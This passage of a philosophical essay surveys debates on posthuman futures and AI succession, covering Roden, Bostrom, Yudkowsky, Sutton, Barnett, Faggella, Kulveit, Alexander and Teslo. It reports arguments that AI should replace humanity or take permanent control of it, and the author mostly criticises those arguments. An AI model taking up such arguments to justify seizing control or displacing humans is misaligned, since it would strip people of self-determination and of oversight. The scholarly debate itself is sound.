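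He considers a similar objection based on the precautionary principle. Every version of the principle places a heavier burden of proof on those who want to do something that might cause great public harm. Some disconnections could be disastrous, and if their effects are emergent, nobody can show beforehand that a particular one will be safe. It would then be wrong to bring one about just to see how it turns out.

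Roden answers that the strictest version of the principle defeats itself. It would forbid anything with uncertain long-term effects, and giving up a technology has uncertain long-term effects too. A more reasonable version would flag activities when there is some evidence that they could lead to a bad disconnection. But he thinks this evidence won't exist until the technology is nearly ready, so even cautious people have to put themselves in a position to see the danger. He concludes that trying to produce posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution.

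Roden is right about the strictest version, but the rest of his answer justifies much less than he wants. It might justify developing a technology until we can tell that it could produce posthumans, but it doesn't justify going on to produce them. At that point a cautious person would have something definite to stop. A disconnection that killed everyone would also leave nobody to assess it, and Roden lists rapid human extinction among the possible outcomes. Even a good result might teach us little about the next case, because he insists that very different technologies could lead to disconnection.

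Roden's own paper contains a better answer. He says that disconnection might come by degrees, with some beings still partly able to talk to humans. We might then learn from small steps and stop if they went badly. But this works only if the early steps are some guide to the later ones, and if they are, we could judge part of the posthuman future in advance.

### Roden's later position

According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Roden still holds in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014) that the only way to find out whether posthumanity is desirable is to create posthumans. He also argues that techniques multiply one another's effects across fields, so that no one really controls where technology goes, and we will most likely identify dangerous techniques too late. This makes precaution look hopeless, but it also weakens his earlier answer, which relied on our being able to spot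 the danger once we got close enough. The reviewer was somewhat surprised that the book ends so optimistically.

Roden (2018) is much more pessimistic about what we could learn than he was in 2013, when he argued that there are no grounds for calling any posthuman uninterpretable in principle. *Disconnection at the Limit* describes "hyperplastic" agents, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to their own bodies without losing the ability to make more. Roden assumes that mental states depend on physical ones but that nobody can infer the mental from the physical. A hyperplastic agent could then never work out what it would believe or want after its next change, so it would have no use for the ideas of belief and desire. We understand one another largely through those ideas, so Roden argues that we couldn't interpret such an agent at all. He admits that the agent is an ideal limit and may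 be impossible in a world like ours.

Roden also argues that if we become posthuman in order to decide whether we should, we have already made the decision, and the people who look back on it may no longer have our original values. He says that we can't deliberate about becoming posthuman "without pre-empting our deliberation", and he now calls this the ethical impasse of the posthuman.

He still says that we can evaluate posthuman prospects only by bringing them about. But he now thinks the disconnection thesis gives us no criteria for telling when a disconnection has happened, so people who made posthumans in order to judge them might not know they had succeeded.

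## The view that present values can judge a future run by posthumans or AI

Nick Bostrom's comment on Vinge, written for the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised, gives a reason for thinking that we can judge the posthuman era in advance. Bostrom took "unknowable" to mean that nobody could know anything about the era. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to steer towards a good version of it, because they couldn't tell what any present action would lead to. This doesn't show that the belief is false, since steering might be pointless. But Vinge didn't act as if it were, and hardly anyone else who writes about the Singularity does.

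Bostrom thought we could predict quite a lot. He expected superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He expected the outcome to follow from the values its makers gave it, because it would be powerful enough to make the world fit them. For each value that influential people might plausibly hold, some arrangement of matter would maximize it, and the world would move towards that arrangement and stay there. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. He admitted that we might know the value and still be unable to picture the result. Nobody can work out what a universe with the greatest possible amount of pleasure would look like, or how its pleasures would feel.

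He also rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and choose worthier goals. He thought this was at most a fact about human psychology. Although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, he saw nothing else implausible about it.

Bostrom doesn't mention Vinge's remark about good and evil, but the park benches are a useful test of it. We can say that a universe of benches with nobody to sit on them is worse than one full of thriving creatures, even though the bench universe is about as alien as a future could be. We couldn't say this if Vinge's remark meant that no present moral idea applies to anything after the Singularity.

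The example doesn't affect Vinge's own reason, because the bench-maker never changes its fundamental values and so is more immutable than any human. But the result would be just as poor if a network of merging minds made the benches, even if nobody could say which part was to blame.

### The fragility of value

Bostrom thought a superintelligence would get the wrong values only if someone made a serious mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, later argued that losing a single human value could ruin the future.

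In 1998 Yudkowsky had held the opposite view. In his comment on Vinge, he warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He reasoned that if moral questions have true answers, minds far more intelligent than ours are more likely to find them and act on them. If those minds exterminated us, he argued, they would have reasons that we would accept if we were as intelligent. He admitted that if morality is not a matter of truth, he could be "suicidally wrong". Vinge replied that he felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment and should therefore be careful. Yudkowsky had presented the Singularity as both good and almost inevitable, and Vinge observed that many of the most successful ideologies combine those claims, whether or not they are true.

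By 2009 Yudkowsky had changed his mind. In *Value is Fragile*, which doesn't mention Vinge, he argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals and "metamorals" in reliable detail. By metamorals he presumably means the standards we use when we revise our morals. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange, nonhuman beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose life stories he could never understand. But he thinks we will get a future like that only if things go right, and that otherwise we will get something dull.

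Yudkowsky supports this by imagining minds with all but one of our values. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might value the feeling of discovery, or of having helped a friend, without caring whether it had discovered anything or had a friend. A third might make real discoveries but not value experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them.

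A superintelligence could judge whether something had gone wrong only by its own values, so it wouldn't object to the loss of something it didn't value. Yudkowsky argues that the human kind of boredom is an accident of our evolution and that intelligence doesn't require it. In his view, most possible goal-seeking machines would explore only for as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found. If he is right, only a mind with something like our boredom would object to becoming the tape loop that worried Vinge.

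This argument is powerful when applied to a single mind that controls everything and pushes its goals as far as they will go, but it is less convincing about other futures. If thousands of kinds of AI shared the galaxy, each lacking a different human value, no single missing value would determine what the whole galaxy was like. Aliens who had evolved to make friends and get bored might also do fairly well by our standards without having inherited anything from us, even if, as Yudkowsky says, the standard for telling improvement from decay exists only in human brains.

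### The case for AI successors

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that AI, or humans augmented by it, will inevitably succeed us. His reasons are that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

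None of this shows that succession would be good, and Sutton grants that it could go well or badly. He has separate reasons for welcoming it. One is that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building intelligence would be a great success in that effort. He also sees it as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, then planets, then life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and improve their own design. Sutton says we can choose to regard them as our offspring and be proud, or to be horrified. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he calls for "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". At another talk, according to NUS News, he called the outcome an "unalloyed good", a much more confident claim than he made to Patel.

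Patel objects that kinship gives us little reason to welcome our successors. Nazis were human, and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton replies that most people have little influence over the future, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present is "pretty bad". Patel points out that a Russian in the 1900s could have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still have wanted to know what kind of change would follow. Patel has the stronger argument, because a bad present is a reason to want something better but isn't evidence that AI successors would be better.

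In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Matthew Barnett argues that future AIs are quite likely to be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. In his view, being made of silicon, or having come from machine learning instead of natural selection, is no reason to count their interests for less. He thinks anyone who wants to treat them very differently from humans should give a specific ethical reason beyond their not being human. His argument doesn't depend on inevitability or on the history of the universe.

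This is hard to answer if AIs are moral patients, and could be harder if there are many of them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, consider the possibility that if moral standing depends on sentience, the interests of near-future AIs might outweigh ours, at least in aggregate. But Barnett's premises support sharing the world with AIs more clearly than leaving it to them, because if two groups matter equally, neither has a duty to disappear.

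Daniel Faggella goes further. In *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*, he describes his interview series, "Worthy Successor", as a search for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Shapiro (2026), who says he once shared Faggella's view, reports in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. Faggella calls what matters "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life.

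Faggella has written of a successor "above man as man is above rodents", a comparison that suggests the best argument for his position. Our distant ancestors were small mammals that couldn't have imagined music or mathematics. Hardly anyone thinks the world would have been better if those mammals had kept it the way they liked it. If other minds could exceed us as much as we exceed them, it would be odd if the best possible future had to be run by creatures like us.

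But we rank ourselves above rodents because of things we value, such as music and mathematics, and ranking a successor above us would also require some standard. Greater intelligence alone isn't enough, because the bench-maker has it. Faggella doesn't approve of every successor either. His interview with Wright (2026) covered two traits that a worthy successor needs and some kinds of succession to avoid. So, like Yudkowsky, he thinks we can tell good posthuman futures from bad ones before they happen. Neither Faggella's description of his series nor Sutton's discussion of succession with Patel mentions Vinge.

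### Replacing humans and handing over control

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, is one of the more thorough criticisms of successionism, the view that it would be good for AI to replace humanity. It mainly explains why the view spreads. Kulveit argues that most people who build advanced AI have heard the arguments that it could be disastrous and also want to think of themselves as good, so it is a relief to believe that replacing humanity would be a heroic step in the history of life. He also lists inevitability among the ideas that make the view attractive, much as Vinge did in 1998, though he doesn't cite Vinge.

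This explanation can't show that successionism is false, and Kulveit doesn't claim that it does. A similar explanation fits the opposite view, since humans have an obvious motive to believe that humans matter most. In an appendix, he objects to successionism directly. He says successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen soon are good. He thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and should do so before making a choice they can't reverse. Most people also want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery.

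The argument for waiting is the best of these, because someone who accepts everything Barnett says about AIs could agree with it. Waiting would harm conscious AIs if they were held in servitude in the meantime. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argues that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. But that is a reason to treat them well, or not to build them yet, and we could do either without handing the future over to them.

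Scott Alexander makes the point about force more vividly in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a blog post that doesn't mention Vinge. It starts with a 2015 quarrel in which Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander imagines a fleet of aliens, more advanced than us and with their own hopes and dreams, coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. He concludes that rights to life, liberty and property matter more here than which species is superior, and that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

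Musk now seems closer to Page. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers thought Musk was endorsing the replacement of humans, although he didn't say in the post what should happen to them.

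Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term "AI successionism" hides how many people want our species replaced. Many who reject AI successionism still want posthumans to take over, as long as they are transformed versions of us. Vinge's best case is similar, except that it leaves room for people who choose not to change.

Others accept a milder outcome, in which humans survive but an AI permanently takes control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, says a developer at a large AI company told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other option. She says many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better possibilities. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says that Amodei, who leads Anthropic, denied in late November that he or the company supports such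 a handover. Williams thinks Amodei's writing suggests otherwise.

Yudkowsky's argument about value requires the goals that shape the future to inherit human values. An AI could in principle have such goals, so the argument is not an objection to handover as such. Teslo complains that even optimistic visions of life after such AI leave little room for human self-determination, an objection that would hold even if the AI governed extremely well.

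### Whether a good future needs separate individuals

Vinge's reason for his remark matters here because those who think we can judge AI successors disagree about whether the successors must be separate individuals. Alexander says he would be more willing to accept them if they were clearly many distinct individuals. He isn't sure they would be, since many copies of a language model working together might resemble a hive mind more than a nation. He also suggests art may come mostly from a drive to impress others, which AIs with a different relationship to individuality might lack.

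At the end of his essay, Yudkowsky lists what he wants from the future, including sentient beings, varied and enjoyable experiences, learning and free choice. He doesn't specify how separate the beings must be, but one of his examples seems to require at least two. He thinks it matters whether a mind that feels it has found the perfect lover really has found one, and a mind that had absorbed everyone else would have nobody left to find. Friendship and generosity also need someone else. Vinge's network could probably still have both, because its minds divide as well as merge, although a friend might not stay separate for long.

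Sutton thinks digital minds might have reasons to stay separate. He asks whether an AI with more computing power should enlarge itself or send out a copy to learn something and report back, a form of splitting and merging. Reabsorbing the copy would be risky because it might have picked up viruses or hidden goals, and could be "your destruction rather than your increment in knowledge". An AI that worried about this would care about the boundaries of its mind, so part of the classical frame might survive for selfish reasons.

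The neuroscientist Erik Hoel agrees with much of Vinge's premise, though he doesn't mention Vinge. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, he argues that murder would mean nothing to a planetary mind, or to a digital one that can copy itself without limit. He concludes that we should keep the future human, because our judgements become less certain as civilisations grow less like ours, until our ethics no longer applies. Roden had similar doubts but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that we have an interest in making posthumans. Hoel's conclusion is more cautious, but if our ethics didn't apply to such a future, we couldn't call it bad either. He treats the preference for a recognisable future as a basic moral principle, and people who don't share it will want a further reason.

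### Whether it needs consciousness

Writers agree more about consciousness. Alexander says it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever. Yudkowsky thinks a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be", though he isn't sure that an unconscious mind could really make discoveries. Martin Rees, the British cosmologist, appears in Faggella's series under the title *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, which makes consciousness the condition for humans to step aside.

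When Sutton explains to Patel why succession is a great transition, he talks about intelligence and design and asks us to take the universe's point of view, but he doesn't mention consciousness. The universe has a point of view only if somebody in it has one. If the designed minds felt nothing, they might fill the galaxy with extraordinary machines without anyone being better off.

The disagreement is largely about which machines would be conscious. Alexander hopes that any information processing sophisticated enough to outcompete us comes with consciousness. He fears that only a few kinds of processing produce it, and notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, while current AIs have nothing similar. Barnett is more confident that future AIs will matter morally. Kulveit opposes successionism but says it is unsound to flatly deny that AIs could be moral patients. The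 uncertainty favours Kulveit's advice to wait before deciding whether to replace humanity, because nobody would be left to discover the mistake if the machines that replaced us were unconscious.

### Whether our own values are the right measure

Even someone certain that AIs would be conscious could wonder why human values should decide what counts as a good life for them. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* quotes a version of this worry that imagines the Romans had fixed their morals in place 2,000 years ago. We are glad they didn't, and people in the distant future may be glad if we don't fix ours.

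Yudkowsky would answer that our ways of changing our minds are among the things that have to survive. Later generations condemned Roman slavery partly because they cared about suffering and fairness, which the Romans also cared about, though much too selectively. A future that improved on us in the same way would still have inherited something from us, but a future of park benches would not, because the bench-maker never considers whether it has treated anyone unfairly.

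Successionists often compare AIs to children, who are entitled to values that seem strange to their parents. Human children, though, are born with most of our psychology, including some capacity for boredom and affection. An AI might get some of this from human writing, but Sutton expects future AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human data. If he is right, that AI would inherit less from us than today's AI does, and Yudkowsky's worry would apply more strongly to it.

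In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent our extinction. If a disaster made extinction unavoidable, a successor might preserve that value and pass it on, which they treat as the purpose of having a successor. On this view, replacing healthy humans with AI would defeat that purpose, and an AI that valued nothing we value could not serve it.

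Sutton is more doubtful about using our values in this way. He asks Patel whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on, and calls it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. But he also wants change to be voluntary, hopes to avoid conflict over the future, and thinks we should be proud of what we create. His case depends on these values, which people hold now. Someone who used no present values could not say that an AI civilisation would be better than ours, or that a universe of park benches would be worse.
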